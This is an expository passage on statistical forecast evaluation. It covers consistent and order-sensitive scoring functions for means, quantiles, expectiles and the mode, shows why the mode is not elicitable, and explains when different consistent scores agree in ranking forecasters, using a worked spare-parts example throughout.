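4. Now hold $b$ fixed and move $a$. The right-hand side stays the same, so the left-hand side must too. The ratio therefore depends only on the forecast, and $S'(x,y) = h(x)\,V(x,y)$ for some function $h$.

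A consistent score can therefore give different weights to different forecasts, through $h$, but not to different outcomes. This is why weighting squared error by the outcome changed the optimal forecast.

Two-point distributions simplify the argument but aren't necessary. Fissler and Ziegel prove Osband's principle for expected scores without them. They assume that the class of distributions contains all mixtures of its members and that, at every forecast, the expected identification function is positive under some of these distributions and negative under others. They also assume that the expected score has a continuous derivative.

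The principle also helps find the optimal forecast under an unfamiliar error measure. For example, the derivative of squared relative error, $(x-y)^2/x^2$, with respect to the forecast $x$ is $(2/x^3)(xy-y^2)$. The second factor has expectation zero when $x = \mathbb{E}[Y^2]/\mathbb{E}[Y]$, so this ratio is the optimal forecast. For spare-part sales, it is 25/2.5 = 10, four times the mean.

### All the scores for the mean

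With $V(x,y)=x-y$, every smooth consistent score for the mean satisfies $S'(x,y) = h(x)(x-y)$. The function $h$ cannot be negative on any interval, since moving away from a true mean there would lower the expected score. It is therefore the second derivative of a convex function $\phi$. If a perfect forecast has a score of zero, integrating from $y$ to $x$ gives

$$S(x,y) = \int_y^x \phi''(r)(r-y)\,dr = \phi(y)-\phi(x)-\phi'(x)(y-x).$$

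Scores of this form are called Bregman functions. The score is the vertical gap, at the outcome $y$, between the graph of $\phi$ and its tangent line at the forecast $x$. This gap is never negative because a convex curve never falls below its tangents.

Every Bregman function is consistent for the mean. The expected score of a forecast $x$, minus that of the true mean $\mu$, is

$$\mathbb{E}\,S(x,Y)-\mathbb{E}\,S(\mu,Y) = \phi(\mu)-\phi(x)-\phi'(x)(\mu-x),$$

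which is the gap at $\mu$ and again cannot be negative. If $\phi$ is strictly convex, the gap is zero only when $x=\mu$, so the score is strictly consistent for distributions under which $Y$ and $\phi(Y)$ have finite expectations.

Choosing $\phi(x)=x^2$ gives **squared error**. Choosing $\phi(x)=-\log x$, for positive quantities, gives **QLIKE**:

$$S(x,y) = \frac{y}{x}-\log\frac{y}{x}-1.$$

QLIKE is short for quasi-likelihood. Apart from terms that do not depend on $x$, it is −2 times the log density of a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $x$, evaluated at a return whose square is $y$. This is why it suits forecasts of volatility.

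| Forecast | Outcome | Squared error | QLIKE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 10 | 25 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 5 | 25 | 0.19 |
| 50 | 100 | 2,500 | 0.31 |

QLIKE depends only on the ratio of outcome to forecast, so a change of units has no effect on it. It penalizes forecasting half the outcome more than forecasting double the outcome. The derivation shows that the mean is still the optimal forecast despite this asymmetry. Savage proved in 1971 that squared error is, up to a constant factor, the only Bregman function that treats forecast and outcome symmetrically. It is also the only one that depends solely on the difference between them.

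QLIKE is infinite when the outcome is zero, but only because of the term $-\log y$. An evaluator can drop the terms that do not involve the forecast and use $\log x + y/x$, which has the same optimal forecast and stays finite for months without sales.

### Quantiles and expectiles

The same integration gives the scores for quantiles. Osband's principle requires $S'(x,y)=h(x)\,(\mathbb{1}(x\ge y)-\alpha)$, and a function $g$ with derivative $h$ replaces $\phi'$. For expectiles, the identification function for the mean and the Bregman function both have different weights for observations above and below the forecast.

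| Functional | Identification function | Consistent scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | $x-y$ | $\phi(y)-\phi(x)-\phi'(x)(y-x)$ |
| $\alpha$-quantile | $\mathbb{1}(x\ge y)-\alpha$ | $(\mathbb{1}(x\ge y)-\alpha)\,(g(x)-g(y))$ |
| $\tau$-expectile | $2\,\lvert\mathbb{1}(x\ge y)-\tau\rvert\,(x-y)$ | $\lvert\mathbb{1}(x\ge y)-\tau\rvert\,(\phi(y)-\phi(x)-\phi'(x)(y-x))$ |

Here $\phi$ is any convex function and $g$ is any nondecreasing function. Savage found the class of consistent scoring functions for the mean, Thomson and Saerens found it for quantiles, and Gneiting found it for expectiles.

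To prove that no other scores are consistent, Gneiting assumes that the score

- is never negative, and is zero when forecast and outcome coincide;
- is continuous in the forecast;
- has a derivative with respect to the forecast that is continuous in the forecast wherever forecast and outcome differ.

Under these conditions, a score is consistent for every distribution confined to a bounded, closed part of the range of outcomes if and only if it has the form in the table. For a score to be strictly consistent for quantiles, $g$ must be strictly increasing and $g(Y)$ must have a finite expectation. Expectiles have the same conditions as the mean.

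The simplest quantile score has $g(x)=x$ and is called the pinball loss. For the 0.9-quantile, the loss is 0.9 per unit when the outcome is above the forecast and 0.1 per unit when it is below. For spare-part sales, the expected loss is 2.25 for a forecast of 0, 1.875 for the mean of 2.5, and 0.75 for the true 0.9-quantile of 10.

With $\alpha=0.5$, the pinball loss is half the absolute error. Choosing $g(x)=\log x$ or $g(x)=-1/x$ gives the absolute difference of logarithms or of reciprocals, both of which are also consistent for the median. Any increasing rescaling $g$ works because it preserves the order of the outcomes, and quantiles depend only on that order.

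In *Elicitation and Identification of Properties*, Steinwart, Pasin and colleagues (2014) prove that, for outcomes on a bounded interval with densities that stay above zero, the pinball loss is the only locally Lipschitz score for a quantile that is convex in the forecast. Other such scores can differ from it only by a constant factor and added terms that depend only on the outcome. Convexity makes a loss easier to minimise when fitting a model.

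### When the mixture test is enough

Gneiting left open whether every functional that passes the mixture test is elicitable. Steinwart and colleagues proved that those with a single real value are, under three conditions.

- The class contains all distributions with a bounded density relative to some fixed finite measure, such as length on a bounded interval.
- The functional is continuous, so that slightly changing the probabilities only slightly changes its value.
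- From any distribution whose value is not at the end of the functional's range, an arbitrarily small change to the density can raise the value, and another can lower it.

The proof first builds an identification function $V(t,y)$. For each number $t$, the distributions whose value lies below $t$ form a convex set, as do those whose value lies above $t$. A plane can separate the two sets, and its equation gives $V(t,y)$. Integrating $V$ over $t$ then gives a score. Lambert had used this approach earlier, but his proof contained an error about how the planes vary with $t$, and Steinwart and colleagues had to find a different argument. The proof shows only that the planes exist, so anyone who wants a usable score still has to find $V$ by other means.

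*Distortion Risk Measures and Elicitability* (2014) notes that quantiles are elicitable only if every valid quantile counts as a correct answer. The smallest valid quantile alone passes the mixture test but is not elicitable, which shows why continuity matters.

Suppose the warehouse sells nothing with probability $p$ and ten parts otherwise. The smallest 0.75-quantile is 0 when $p$ is exactly 0.75, but 10 when $p$ is slightly lower. A strictly consistent score would have to give 10 the better expected score for every $p$ just below 0.75, and give 0 the better expected score at 0.75 itself. But the difference between the two expected scores changes continuously with $p$, so it cannot switch sign without passing through zero, where the two forecasts would tie. Strict consistency rules out such a tie, so no strictly consistent score exists for the smallest 0.75-quantile.

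### The mode

For discrete outcomes, the mode, or most probable value, is elicitable. The zero-one score is 0 if the forecast equals the outcome and 1 otherwise, so its expectation is the probability of being wrong. For spare-part sales, the expected score is 0.25 for a forecast of 0, 0.75 for a forecast of 10 and 1 for the mean of 2.5. The score ignores how close a wrong forecast is to the outcome, which affects the order of wrong forecasts.

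If the outcome has a density, every number has probability zero, so every forecast has an expected zero-one score of 1. One remedy is to count a forecast as correct if it lies within a distance $c$ of the outcome. The optimal forecast is then the midpoint of the interval of length $2c$ that contains the most probability. If the density is continuous, this midpoint approaches the mode as $c$ shrinks, but for any fixed $c$ the two can differ. Gneiting left open whether some other score would elicit the mode exactly.

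Heinrich proved in *The mode functional is not elicitable* (2014) that no such scoring function exists for the mode over the class of densities with a unique highest point. The proof uses densities with a tall, extremely narrow peak that contains almost no probability. A sample of any size may contain no observation near such a peak.

Such densities are rarely needed to model real data, and Heinrich's definition of "unimodal" allowed other, lower peaks. *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* (Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler, 2021) therefore considers only continuous densities with a single peak of any height, and shows that the mode is still not elicitable.

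Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler start from a flat density on an interval that contains two points, $x_1$ and $x_2$. If the density is raised very slightly towards a peak at $x_1$, a strictly consistent scoring function must give $x_1$ a better expected score than $x_2$. If the slight peak is at $x_2$ instead, the order must reverse. As the peaks flatten out, both densities approach the flat one, so the two forecasts must have equal expected scores under the flat density. Since this holds for every interval containing both points, the two forecasts must receive the same score for almost every outcome, which means the scoring function cannot distinguish any two forecasts.

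The mode passes the mixture test because if two densities peak at the same point, their mixture does too. It was the first functional shown to pass the test without being elicitable. The theorem of Steinwart and colleagues doesn't apply to the mode because it isn't continuous. A tiny change to a nearly flat density can move the peak a long way.

Unlike the variance, the mode does not gain a strictly consistent score when forecasters also report additional quantities. According to *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties* (2015), its complexity is infinite when components must have identification functions, so no finite list of such components determines it. Some of the ECB's respondents report the mode of their inflation forecast. No strictly consistent score therefore exists for their answers unless the class of distributions is much narrower, such as the symmetric densities with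 a single peak, for which squared error works. The ECB could instead divide inflation into ranges, ask for the most probable range and apply the zero-one score.

### Lists of several numbers

For functionals that consist of several numbers, such as a mean and a variance, passing the mixture test is not enough either. *Vector-Valued Property Elicitation* (Frongillo and Kash, 2015) gives a counterexample.

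By Osband's principle, the derivative of a consistent score has the form $h(x)V(x,y)$. With a single number, any such function that can be integrated over $x$ is the derivative of some score. The difficulty arises with several numbers, where $h(x)$ is a matrix and the product must be the gradient of a score. Differentiating the score by the first number and then the second must give the same result as the reverse order, and sometimes no suitable matrix satisfies this condition.

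Navas (2026), in *Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry*, studied a family of averages of shares that add up to one, such as the market shares of several firms. A parameter $\alpha$ runs from −1, which gives the ordinary mean, to 1, which gives a rescaled geometric mean. Navas found that every average in the family has an identification function, but that with three or more firms, only the averages at −1, 0 and 1 have a strictly consistent score smooth enough for Osband's principle to apply. A statistician can estimate the others by setting the sample mean of the identification function to zero, but has no such score for ranking two forecasts of them.

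## Why must the ranking respect the direction of the error?

A strictly consistent score ranks the true value ahead of every other forecast, but an evaluator usually has to choose between two forecasts that are both wrong. Suppose the warehouse's true mean is 2.5 parts a month, and two analysts forecast 5 and 7.5. Strict consistency ensures that 2.5 would rank ahead of both, but it doesn't determine which of the two ranks higher. Fissler and Ziegel (2018), in *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions*, point out that strict consistency by itself justifies a comparison only if one of the two forecasts is exactly right.

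### Two errors on the same side

Order sensitivity fills this gap. A scoring function $S$ is order sensitive for a functional if, for every distribution $F$ in the class, with true value $t$, and for any two forecasts $x$ and $z$,

$$z \le x \le t \ \text{ or } \ t \le x \le z \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathbb{E}_F\,S(x,Y) \le \mathbb{E}_F\,S(z,Y).$$

Under an order-sensitive scoring function, a forecast that lies between the true value and another forecast never has the higher expected score. The order sensitivity is strict if the nearer forecast has the lower expected score whenever the two differ.

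Every order-sensitive score is also consistent, so the two conditions for a meaningful ranking are not independent. The definition of order sensitivity allows $x$ to equal the true value $t$. Since $t$ lies between itself and any other forecast, its expected score is never higher than the other forecast's, which is what consistency requires.

The excess of a forecast is its expected score minus the expected score of the true value. Under squared error, the forecast of 5 has an excess of 6.25 and the forecast of 7.5 has an excess of 25, so squared error ranks them correctly. Absolute error gets the order wrong for the mean. The expected absolute error is 3 for a forecast of one part and 3.5 for a forecast of two, although both forecasts are too low and two is nearer to the mean of 2.5.

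For some scores, the right order follows from convexity. Squared error and the pinball loss are convex in the forecast, so their expected values are convex too, and a convex function never falls as you move away from its lowest point. QLIKE is not convex in the forecast $x$, and when the true mean is 1, its expected value is $\log x + 1/x$, apart from terms that do not involve $x$. This curve rises everywhere above 1 but bends downwards once $x$ passes 2, so a general proof cannot rely on convexity.

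### Effective, accuracy-rewarding, order sensitive

The idea comes from work on forecasts of whole distributions. A scoring rule evaluates a predictive distribution, just as a scoring function evaluates a single-number forecast. It is strictly proper if forecasters get the best expected score only by reporting the distribution they believe. In *Effective Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Forecasts*, Friedman (1983) defined a stricter property. A rule is "effective" for a given measure of distance if the expected score gets steadily worse as the reported distribution gets further from the true one. Two well-known rules, the quadratic and the spherical, are effective for suitable distances.

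Nau (1985), in *Should Scoring Rules be "Effective"?*, doubted that we should require scoring rules to be effective. Supporters had argued that effectiveness keeps forecasters close to their true probabilities when they have to choose from a limited set of distributions. Nau concluded that effectiveness adds a form of transitivity to strict properness rather than this kind of monotonicity, and that the transitivity is hard to justify from the way forecasters behave.

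The transitivity arises because a distance is the same in both directions, so an effective rule links the preferences of people with different beliefs. Suppose someone who believes $P$ would rather report $Q$ than $R$, and someone who believes $R$ would rather report $P$ than $Q$. Then someone who believes $Q$ must prefer reporting $P$ to $R$. The logarithmic rule, which depends only on the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome, is strictly proper but violates this transitivity. Nau also showed that no rule is effective for two standard distances, one based on the total difference between distributions and the other on the largest difference.

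In 2008, Lambert, Pennock and Shoham introduced "accuracy-rewarding" scores for forecasts of functionals. Under their condition, which covers forecasts of several numbers at once, one forecast must score better than another if it is nearer the truth in some components and no farther from it in the rest. Steinwart and colleagues credit the name "order sensitivity" to a 2012 version of a paper by Lambert.

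Strictly consistent scores for a single number are order sensitive under weak conditions. For this result, Fissler and Ziegel cite Nau's paper, a 2013 version of Lambert's, and a 2015 paper by Bellini and Bignozzi. The proof that follows uses Nau's idea of mixing two distributions.

### Why consistency usually brings the right order

The functional's value must change continuously as the weight in a mixture shifts from one distribution to another. The class of distributions must also contain every mixture of its members and, for each permitted forecast, a distribution for which that forecast is correct.

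Let $F$ be the true distribution, with value $t$. Let $z$ be the farther forecast and $x$ a different forecast between $z$ and $t$.

1. Choose a distribution $G$ for which $z$ is the correct forecast.
2. Form the mixture $H = \lambda F + (1-\lambda)G$. At $\lambda=0$ its value is $z$, and at $\lambda=1$ its value is $t$. Since the value moves continuously, it passes through $x$ on the way. Fix a $\lambda$ at which it equals $x$. This $\lambda$ is positive, because $x$ differs from $z$.
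3. Under $H$, the forecast $x$ is correct and $z$ is wrong. Strict consistency gives
$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_F S(x,Y) + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_G S(x,Y) \;<\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_F S(z,Y) + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_G S(z,Y).$$
4. Rearranging,
$$\lambda\,\big[\mathbb{E}_F S(z,Y) - \mathbb{E}_F S(x,Y)\big] \;>\; (1-\lambda)\,\big[\mathbb{E}_G S(x,Y) - \mathbb{E}_G S(z,Y)\big].$$
5. Under $G$, the forecast $z$ is correct, so the right-hand side is not negative. The left-hand side is therefore positive, and $x$ has the lower expected score under $F$.

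If the score is consistent but not strictly so, the same steps show that $x$ has no higher an expected score than $z$.

In the example of the two analysts, $F$ is the true distribution, in which the warehouse sells ten parts with probability 0.25. Under a second distribution, $G$, it sells ten with probability 0.75, so the correct mean is 7.5. An equal mixture of $F$ and $G$ has mean 5. The expected squared errors are as follows.

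| Probability of selling ten parts | Forecast 5 | Forecast 7.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 (the true distribution) | 25 | 43.75 |
| 0.75 | 25 | 18.75 |
| 0.5 (the mixture) | 25 | 31.25 |

The forecast of 7.5 scores better by 6.25 in the second row. But it must score worse in the third row, which is the average of the other two, so it must score worse by more than 6.25 in the first. The same argument applies to any other strictly consistent score for the mean, though the numbers would differ.

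Every permitted forecast must be correct for some distribution, because otherwise a strictly consistent score can rank a worse forecast above a better one. Sales, for example, are never negative, so no distribution of sales has a mean of −1 or −5. An evaluator could use squared error but replace it with $y^2+2$ for the forecast −1 and $y^2+1$ for the forecast −5. Both scores are worse than the $y^2$ given to a forecast of 0, which never scores better on average than the true mean. The modified score is therefore still strictly consistent, yet it ranks −5 above −1. The evaluator can avoid this problem by rejecting impossible forecasts.

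Identification functions provide another proof. Steinwart and colleagues write the difference between two expected scores as an integral. If the score's derivative is $h(r)V(r,y)$, as in Osband's principle, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,S(x,Y) - \mathbb{E}\,S(z,Y) = \int_z^x h(r)\,\mathbb{E}\,V(r,Y)\,dr.$$

With the usual choice of sign, the expectation of $V$ is negative below the true value and positive above it. Moving the forecast towards the true value therefore lowers the expected score, provided that $h$ is not negative. Steinwart and colleagues prove that a continuous functional that meets their other conditions is elicitable if and only if it has an order-sensitive score.

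The integral is useful for more than the proof because it gives the size of the excess, while mixing gives only its sign.

### The excess for quantiles

A quantile can jump as the mixing weights change, for instance from 0 to 10 parts in the warehouse example. Fissler and Ziegel rule out jumps by assuming smooth distributions with a positive density. A direct calculation does not need this assumption.

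Write $F(t)$ for the probability of an outcome at or below $t$, and let $q$ be a true $\alpha$-quantile. Under the pinball loss, raising the forecast from $t$ by a small amount adds $1-\alpha$ per unit if the outcome is at or below $t$, and saves $\alpha$ per unit if the outcome is above. The expected change per unit is

$$(1-\alpha)F(t) - \alpha\,(1-F(t)) = F(t)-\alpha.$$

Adding up these changes from the true quantile to the forecast gives the excess:

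$$\mathbb{E}\,S(x,Y)-\mathbb{E}\,S(q,Y)=\int_q^x \big(F(t)-\alpha\big)\,dt.$$

Above $q$, the integrand is at least zero because at least a share $\alpha$ of the probability lies at or below $q$. Below $q$, the integrand is at most zero, but integrating from $q$ down to the forecast reverses the sign, so the excess is again at least zero. The excess therefore never decreases as the forecast moves farther from $q$ in either direction.

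The 0.9-quantile of spare-part sales is 10, and $F(t)$ equals 0.75 between 0 and 10. Each part below 10 therefore adds 0.15 to a forecast's expected loss, so the excess is 0.75 for a forecast of 5 and 1.5 for a forecast of 0. Above 10, $F(t)$ is 1 and each additional part adds 0.1.

For the other quantile scores, if the rescaling $g$ is smooth, its derivative appears in the integral as a non-negative factor, so it cannot change the order. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* proves order sensitivity for all regular consistent scores, for quantiles under any distribution and for expectiles under any distribution with a finite mean. "Regular" is a mild technical condition that allows $g$ to have jumps.

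The formula also accounts for Hannah's win over Penny when both reported medians in the failure-time simulation of Taggart and colleagues. The part of the failure time that neither knew has $F(t)=1-e^{-t}$, and absolute error is twice the pinball loss for the median, so the excess is $2\int (F(t)-\tfrac12)\,dt$. For a forecast that is $d$ months above the true median, this comes to

$$d + e^{-d} - 1,$$

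where $d$ is negative if the forecast is too low. Penny's forecast was 0.347 months too low, which gives an excess of 0.068, the same as the gap between the two average scores in the simulation.

The size of the excess is a poor guide to the size of the error when the distribution is unknown. At level 0.74, the true quantile of spare-part sales is 0, because $F(0)$ is 0.75. A forecast of 10 has an excess of only 0.1 under the pinball loss. At level 0.9, a forecast that is 10 too low has an excess of 1.5.

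Fissler and Ziegel prove a weaker link between a forecast's expected score and its distance from the true value. They assume the conditions of the mixing proof, a closed set of permitted forecasts, and an expected score that is continuous in the forecast. A strictly consistent score is then "self-calibrated", which means that for every tolerance there is a positive threshold such that any forecast whose excess is below it lies within the tolerance of the true value. But the threshold depends on the true distribution. For a tolerance of five parts, the pinball loss has a threshold of 0.05 in the first warehouse case and 0.5 in the second. An evaluator who doesn't know the distribution therefore cannot convert a small difference in scores into a distance.

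### A target that jumps

The zero-one score is strictly consistent for the mode of a discrete outcome, but it is not order sensitive. Suppose the possible outcomes are 0, 1, 2 and 3, with the probabilities below, so the mode is 0.

| Forecast | Probability | Expected zero-one score | Expected absolute error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
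| 3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

The zero-one score correctly ranks 0, the mode, first. But it ranks the three wrong forecasts in the reverse of their order by distance from the mode, with 3 above 2 and 2 above 1. Absolute error, whose target is the median, doesn't have this problem. Every number from 1 to 2 is a median here, and the expected absolute error rises as the forecast moves away from that range in either direction.

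The reversal appears only when we average the zero-one score over several outcomes. The score never falls as the forecast moves away from any single outcome.

The mixing proof fails for the mode at its second step. If we mix the distribution in the table with one in which outcome 3 is certain, and gradually increase the weight of the second, the mode stays at 0 until that weight reaches 1/11 and then jumps to 3. No mixture has mode 1 or 2, so there is no distribution to use for the comparison.

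No strictly consistent score for the mode is order sensitive. Fissler and Ziegel report that Lambert proved that, for functionals with separate, discrete values, either all strictly consistent scores are order sensitive or none are, and the zero-one score is not.

For the mode, a short argument shows why. Suppose a score were both strictly consistent and order sensitive. Give outcomes 0 and 2 the same probability $a$, and give outcome 1 a smaller probability $b$. If you shift a little probability towards 0, the mode is 0, and forecast 1 must score no worse than forecast 2. If you shift a little towards 2 instead, the mode is 2, and forecast 2 must beat forecast 1. Expected scores change continuously with the probabilities, so without any shift the two forecasts must tie. With $a=0.5$ and $b=0$, the tie means that

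$$S(1,0)+S(1,2) = S(2,0)+S(2,2).$$

The forecasts must also tie with $a=0.4$ and $b=0.2$. Subtracting a suitable multiple of the first equation from the second gives $S(1,1)=S(2,1)$. But when outcome 1 is certain, the mode is 1, and strict consistency requires $S(1,1)<S(2,1)$.

This limits what the ECB could learn by asking for the most probable range of inflation and applying the zero-one score. Over a long record, the score would favour respondents who name likely ranges, which is reasonable, but it would not show whose wrong answers were nearer the most probable range. If distance matters, the ECB could number the ranges in order, ask for the median range and score the answers by absolute error.

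### Errors on opposite sides

Order sensitivity does not determine which of two forecasts scores better if one is too high and the other too low. Suppose the true mean is 1, and the forecasts are 0.5 and 2. The table gives the excess for each forecast under two scores that are strictly consistent for the mean.

| Forecast | Squared error | QLIKE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.19 |

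Squared error ranks 0.5 ahead of 2, and QLIKE reverses that order. Both scores are strictly order sensitive, so both rank 0.5 ahead of 0.25 and 2 ahead of 4. They differ in how heavily they penalize an error on one side relative to an error on the other.

The integral for the excess shows where the disagreement comes from. For a smooth Bregman function and a true mean $\mu$, the excess is

$$\int_\mu^x \phi''(r)\,(r-\mu)\,dr.$$

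The factor $\phi''(r)$ is 2 everywhere for squared error but $1/r^2$ for QLIKE. The QLIKE factor is between 1 and 4 when $r$ is between 0.5 and 1, and at most 1 when $r$ is between 1 and 2. QLIKE therefore penalizes errors below the mean more heavily than errors of the same size above it. Asking for the mean requires only that this factor not be negative.

An evaluator might want to rank forecasts by distance alone, so that equal errors in either direction have equal excess expected score. Fissler and Ziegel call this metrical order sensitivity. They prove that, under regularity conditions, a functional with a single real value has at most one such score, apart from constant factors and added terms that depend only on the outcome. For the mean, that score is squared error.

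Quantiles usually have no consistent scoring function that gives equal excesses to errors of the same size in opposite directions. Take absolute error and the median of an exponential distribution. For the remaining part of the failure time, the excess is $d+e^{-d}-1$, where $d$ is the forecast minus the median. A forecast half a month too low therefore has an excess of 0.149, and one half a month too high has an excess of 0.107. A different choice of $g$ could equalise the two, but the same $g$ would have to work for every other distribution in the class.

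Fissler and Ziegel show that, under regularity conditions, a scoring function cannot rank forecasts of a quantile by distance from the true value alone if the class contains all mixtures of its members and all shifted copies of at least one distribution. Such a ranking would require the expected score to be equal at equal distances above and below the true quantile. For quantiles other than the median, this leads to contradictory requirements on the derivative of $g$. For the median, it would require every distribution in the class to be symmetric, but mixing a symmetric distribution with a shifted copy of itself in unequal proportions generally produces an asymmetric one. If the class contains only symmetric distributions, absolute error does rank forecasts of the median by distance.

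When the evaluator scored their means by absolute error, Penny beat Hannah, and their errors were also on opposite sides of the median. Hannah's forecast was 0.307 months above it and Penny's was 0.193 months below. Penny's forecast was nearer, but order sensitivity does not guarantee that it has the lower expected score. The comparison requires the formula, which gives excess expected scores of 0.043 for Hannah and 0.020 for Penny. The difference matches the 0.023 in the simulation.

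The condition also concerns a single true distribution. Over many periods, it determines the ranking if one forecaster's forecast always lies between the truth and the other's, but not if each forecaster is nearer in some periods.

### Forecasts with several numbers

If a forecast consists of several numbers, such as the mean demand for each of two products, "between" no longer has an obvious meaning. Fissler and Ziegel distinguish three versions of order sensitivity.

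- **Componentwise:** if each number in one forecast lies between the true value and the corresponding number in the other, the first forecast does not have the higher expected score.
- **On line segments:** the expected score never falls as the forecast moves away from the true values in a straight line.
- **Metrical:** the forecast at the smaller distance from the true values does not have the higher expected score.

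The metrical version implies the componentwise version, which implies the version on line segments, and all three imply consistency. The componentwise version is essentially the "accuracy-rewarding" condition of 2008. Fissler and Ziegel describe it in economic terms as rewarding Pareto improvements, which improve one number without making another worse.

A strictly consistent score can violate it. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the forecast minus the outcome for two products, and consider

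$$S = d_1^2 + d_2^2 + 1.8\,d_1 d_2.$$

This is a quadratic score whose matrix has ones on the diagonal and 0.9 off it. Suppose both true means are 0, as they might be for departures from normal demand. The cross terms with the random part of the outcome average to zero, as they do for ordinary squared error, so the excess of a forecast $(x_1,x_2)$ is $x_1^2+x_2^2+1.8x_1x_2$.

| Forecast | Excess |
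| --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, −1) | 0.2 |
| (2, −2) | 0.8 |
| (1, 1) | 3.8 |

The forecasts (1, 0) and (1, −1) are equally wrong about the first product, and (1, 0) is right about the second. Yet (1, −1) has a much lower, and therefore better, expected score. Even (2, −2) scores better than (1, 0), although it is farther from the truth in both components. Along any straight line from the truth, closer forecasts score better, because doubling both errors multiplies the excess expected score by four.

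To see what this score rewards, write the excess as

$$0.9\,(x_1+x_2)^2 + 0.1\,(x_1^2+x_2^2).$$

The score gives most of its weight to the error in the total. A manager who has to fit both products into one storeroom might reasonably prefer (1, −1) because the two errors cancel, but one who reorders each product separately would not. The score is strictly consistent for both means, but it is the wrong one for judging who forecasts the individual products better.

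Strict componentwise order sensitivity requires the best report for the first product to be its true mean, whatever the forecaster reports for the second. The quadratic score does not meet this requirement, because a forecaster who reports 1 for the first product does best by reporting −0.9 for the second. Fissler and Ziegel prove that, under smoothness conditions, every strictly componentwise order-sensitive score for a vector of means is a sum of separate scores, one for each number. Conversely, any sum of strictly order-sensitive scores for the individual numbers is strictly componentwise order sensitive.

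For vectors of different quantiles, there is little choice because, under regularity conditions, all strictly consistent scores are sums of this kind. Means are unusual in allowing scores that combine the errors. Frongillo and Kash show that such scores exist for vectors of means and for vectors of ratios of means with a common denominator. They also give evidence for a conjecture that, apart from transformations of these vectors, no others have such scores.

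The componentwise version also requires each number to be elicitable by itself, because holding the other numbers in the report fixed leaves a strictly consistent score for that number alone. The variance has no such score, so no score for a mean and a variance can be strictly order sensitive componentwise. The same is true of Value at Risk reported together with Expected Shortfall.

Requiring a score to rank vectors by distance is even more restrictive. For several means, the sum of squared errors with equal weights ranks forecasts by their straight-line distance from the truth. Fissler and Ziegel prove that it is essentially the only score that does so, and that under the same regularity conditions no score ranks vectors of means by the sum of the absolute errors in the components. Straight-line distance also depends on the units. If a forecast contains a temperature in degrees and rainfall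 in millimetres, switching the rainfall to centimetres can change which of two forecasts is nearer the truth.

The mixing proof still works when a forecast consists of several numbers, but the result is weaker. As the mixture moves from $G$ to $F$, its functional values trace a path from the wrong forecast to the true values, and the expected score falls along that path. The expected score therefore has no local minimum except at the truth. But the path can curve and miss most of the forecasts that one would describe as lying between its endpoints, whereas with a single number it has to pass through every value in between.

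The joint score for a mean $m$ and a variance $v$ from the previous section, $(m-y)^2+(v+m^2-y^2)^2$, is an example. Suppose an asset's price is equally likely to rise or fall by 5, so the change has mean 0 and variance 25. One forecaster is certain the price will rise by 5, so reports a mean of 5 and a variance of 0.

| Reported mean and variance | Position | Excess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 and 0 | the first forecaster's report | 25 |
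| 2.5 and 18.75 | halfway to the truth by mixing | 6.25 |
| 2.5 and 12.5 | halfway to the truth in a straight line | 45.3 |

Mixing the true distribution equally with a certain rise of 5 gives a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 18.75. Reporting these values gives a much lower excess, as follows from the proof. The straight-line midpoint, which is not on the path, halves the first forecaster's error in both the mean and the variance but has a worse expected score than the first forecaster's report. This is because the first forecaster's two errors cancel in the second moment, $v+m^2$, giving the correct value of 25, while the midpoint's second moment is only 18.75.

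## When do two consistent scoring functions rank the same forecasters differently?

Squared error and QLIKE are both strictly consistent for the mean, yet they rank forecasts of 0.5 and 2 in opposite orders when the true mean is 1. That example uses a single distribution, but an evaluator usually compares two long series of forecasts, and the true mean changes from period to period. Whether the two functions still disagree when scores are averaged over the series depends on what each forecaster knows and how well they use it.

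### Forecasts made with different information

Suppose the warehouse's largest customer overhauls its machines in half of all months. The warehouse sells ten parts with probability 0.45 in an overhaul month and 0.05 in any other month, so over all months the probability is still 0.25 and the mean is still 2.5.

A clerk who never sees the overhaul calendar forecasts 2.5 every month. A planner who has the calendar forecasts 4.5 in overhaul months and 0.5 in the others. A forecaster's information set is everything they can use, and the conditional distribution is the distribution of the outcome given that information. A forecast is ideal if it equals the value of the functional under the conditional distribution, as both the clerk's and the planner's forecasts do. The planner knows everything the clerk knows and more, so their information sets are nested.

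Forecasters can fall short of the ideal through misspecification or estimation error. A model is misspecified if no choice of its parameters gives the right conditional value, as when someone fits a straight line to a curved relationship. Estimation error arises even in a correct model, because the forecaster has to estimate the parameters from limited data. A planner who has seen only ten overhaul months might put the probability of a sale at 0.3 or 0.6 instead of the true 0.45.

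The planner's expected squared error is 14.75 and the clerk's is 18.75. Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The role of the information set for forecasting*, proved that for any elicitable functional and every strictly consistent score, extra information lowers the expected score unless the two forecasts always coincide. The planner can't do worse than the clerk in expectation, because the planner could always have reported the clerk's 2.5.

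Two forecasts can be the same even when one is based on substantially more information. In an example from Holzmann and Eulert, a coin toss decides which of two normal distributions produces the outcome. The distributions have different spreads but the same quantile at the level of interest. A forecaster who sees the coin knows much more about the outcome than one who doesn't, but both report the same quantile and get the same score.

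### When every consistent score agrees

Patton (2019), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, used this result to say when the choice among consistent scores does not matter. He assumes that

- one forecaster's information set contains the other's, and the extra information changes the forecast at least some of the time;
- the forecasters' models have no estimation error;
- the models are correctly specified for the functional.

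Under these conditions, squared error ranks two forecasts of the mean in the same order as every other strictly consistent score. The better-informed forecaster has the lower expected score under all of them, so comparing expected squared errors is enough to identify that forecaster. Patton proves the same for quantiles, with the pinball loss in place of squared error, and for forecasts of whole distributions. If the conditional distribution is symmetric, squared error and absolute error also agree with each other. These results concern expected scores, and the observed ranking over a short record can still differ by chance.

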